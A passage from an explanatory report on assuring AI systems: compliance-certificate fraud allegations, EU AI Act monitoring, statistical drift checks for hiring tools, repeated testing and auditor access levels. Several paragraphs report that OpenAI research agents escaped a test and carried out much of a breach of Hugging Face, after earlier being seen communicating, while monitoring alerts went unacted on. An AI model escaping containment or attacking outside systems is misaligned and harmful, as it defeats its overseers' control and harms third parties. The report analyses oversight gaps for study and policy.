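Little is established beyond the accusation and the denial. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, whose title treats the allegations as proven, reports that the startup investor Y Combinator cut its ties with Delve and that a class action followed. Neither event proves the allegations, since an investor can have many reasons for leaving and anyone can file a lawsuit. The repeated wording is also weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because auditors use templates and much of a SOC 2 report is standard. It would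 be far more damaging if clients confirmed that the recorded board meetings never took place, or if an auditor's conclusions turned out to predate the audit.

The case matters to buyers whatever the outcome. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies may be liable if they relied on flawed certificates. An employer could reduce this risk by contacting the auditor directly and asking to see the evidence behind one or two findings.

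### Monitoring after the sale

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how it performs for as long as customers use it, and check that it still complies with the Act. Employers that use such a system must also monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents. These duties apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

Monitoring should catch an update that changes the rankings, and may catch a change of use if the vendor can see what kind of vacancy each ranking was for. It is poorly suited to detecting harm that the data doesn't reveal. Few employers know which of their rejected applicants were carers, and asking every applicant would intrude on their privacy. The vendor also depends on records that its customers hold and may not want to share, particularly if the records could be used in a discrimination case.

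The Act would probably have done little about the July incident. Its rules mostly concern systems that companies sell or put into use, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert two weeks before the attack, but someone with the authority to stop the tests also needed to understand it.

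### Updating the assurance case from live data

A vendor can link the claims in its assurance case to measurements, as a driverless-car company does under UL 4600, so that a claim lapses when its measurement crosses a limit.

Some of these checks take little time or effort. A program can compare the version, the instructions and the supplier's model with those in the assurance case, and flag the case as out of date if any of them differ. This would have caught the edit on Tuesday afternoon, but it would miss a change to the supplier's model if the supplier kept the same name for it.

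Checks on outcomes take longer. Suppose an update cuts the share of women in the top group from 24% to 18%, while the share of men stays at 30%, so the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With equal numbers of men and women, the vendor would typically need about 640 applications before the whole 95% interval for the ratio lay below 0.8. At 400 applications a month, that takes about seven weeks. If the ratio fell only to 0.7, the vendor would need about 2,600 applications, which would take six and a half months, and it might well have released another update by then.

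The vendor could act on weaker evidence, but this would cause more false alarms. Even under the strict rule, a tool with a true ratio of exactly 0.8 would trigger at least one false alarm a year about 26% of the time if the vendor checked each month's applications separately. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may take the next alarm less seriously.

Live data also can't show that the list of dangers is complete. If OpenAI had had an assurance case claiming that "agents cannot communicate", the team that saw them communicating in May could have recorded this as a defeater. The tests should then have stopped until someone dealt with it. This would have worked only if the team knew the case existed and OpenAI accepted the delay.

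### Repeating the tests

Repeated testing is the best way to detect unannounced changes by a supplier. The vendor could resubmit its 300 pairs of CVs after every known change and on a few random days each month. Rerunning the test takes little effort, though someone has to examine the results and decide whether to withdraw the tool.

A fixed test becomes less useful over time because developers can adjust the tool until it passes. An outside tester should keep some of the CVs secret and replace them regularly. The employer could also run its own pairs of CVs through the tool, using its own settings and vacancies. This would expose a false report from the vendor, since the employer would not be relying on paperwork. But small employers may lack the time or skill to do this, and the vendor's contract might forbid it.

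Testing frontier models can itself be dangerous. The July attack happened during a test, and testing such models more often creates more opportunities for similar escapes. OpenAI says it is building more isolated environments, restricting internet access and using much more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning. These measures make each test more expensive.

### Graded access for auditors

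An auditor can't discover omissions in a document if the company controls everything the auditor sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage and more than 30 other experts, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how deep an audit went. It appeared with the launch of AVERI, Brundage's non-profit that promotes such audits. Level 1 is a time-limited audit with restricted access, which is roughly today's practice, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Level 4 is continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception by the company.

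The paper recommends that audits cover models that developers use only internally, which would include OpenAI's research model. Audits at higher levels should also catch false documents, because the auditor would examine the systems and records directly. A buyer who saw "level 1" on a report would at least know that the auditor's examination had been limited.

Wijk and colleagues had limited access for their investigation at OpenAI. They spent six days on the premises over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, and the scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of its investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any important removals. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable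 AI agents". More time helped, because they did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name.

The investigators took no payment, but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

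Deeper access also brings risks, since each outsider with access to an unreleased model is another person someone might steal it from. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines these risks and possible controls for closed models, but says its list is not exhaustive. Continuous auditing would also be expensive. AVERI had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million to cover a staff of 14. Its funders include AI company employees and the AI Underwriting Company, which developed the AIUC-1 standard and would benefit if audits became common.

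### The British plan for an auditing profession

Better access helps little if auditors don't know what to look for. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists finding enough qualified auditors as one challenge for AVERI's proposal. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to assure the quality of AI auditors and chose to start by forming a consortium to develop a profession.

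The consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills an auditor needs and work out what information auditors require from the companies they examine, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on the auditing profession. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, the trade association leads the industry advisory group. Some of techUK's members sell AI products, so they have an interest in what auditors may ask to see.

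Training should make auditors better at noticing that a certificate excludes the tool, that a test used the wrong kind of vacancy, or that 300 pairs of CVs came from only ten originals. It can't help them catch an update released a month after they leave, and it doesn't change who chooses and pays them, which mattered a great deal in Gujarat.

The government expects the assurance market to grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035 if it can remove the barriers to adopting AI. At that growth rate, about 30% a year, the profession would have to train people roughly as fast while still working out what to teach them. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, notes that questions remain about what good AI assurance looks like. As long as the code of ethics is voluntary, a vendor whose auditor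 refuses to sign can look for another auditor who hasn't adopted the code.
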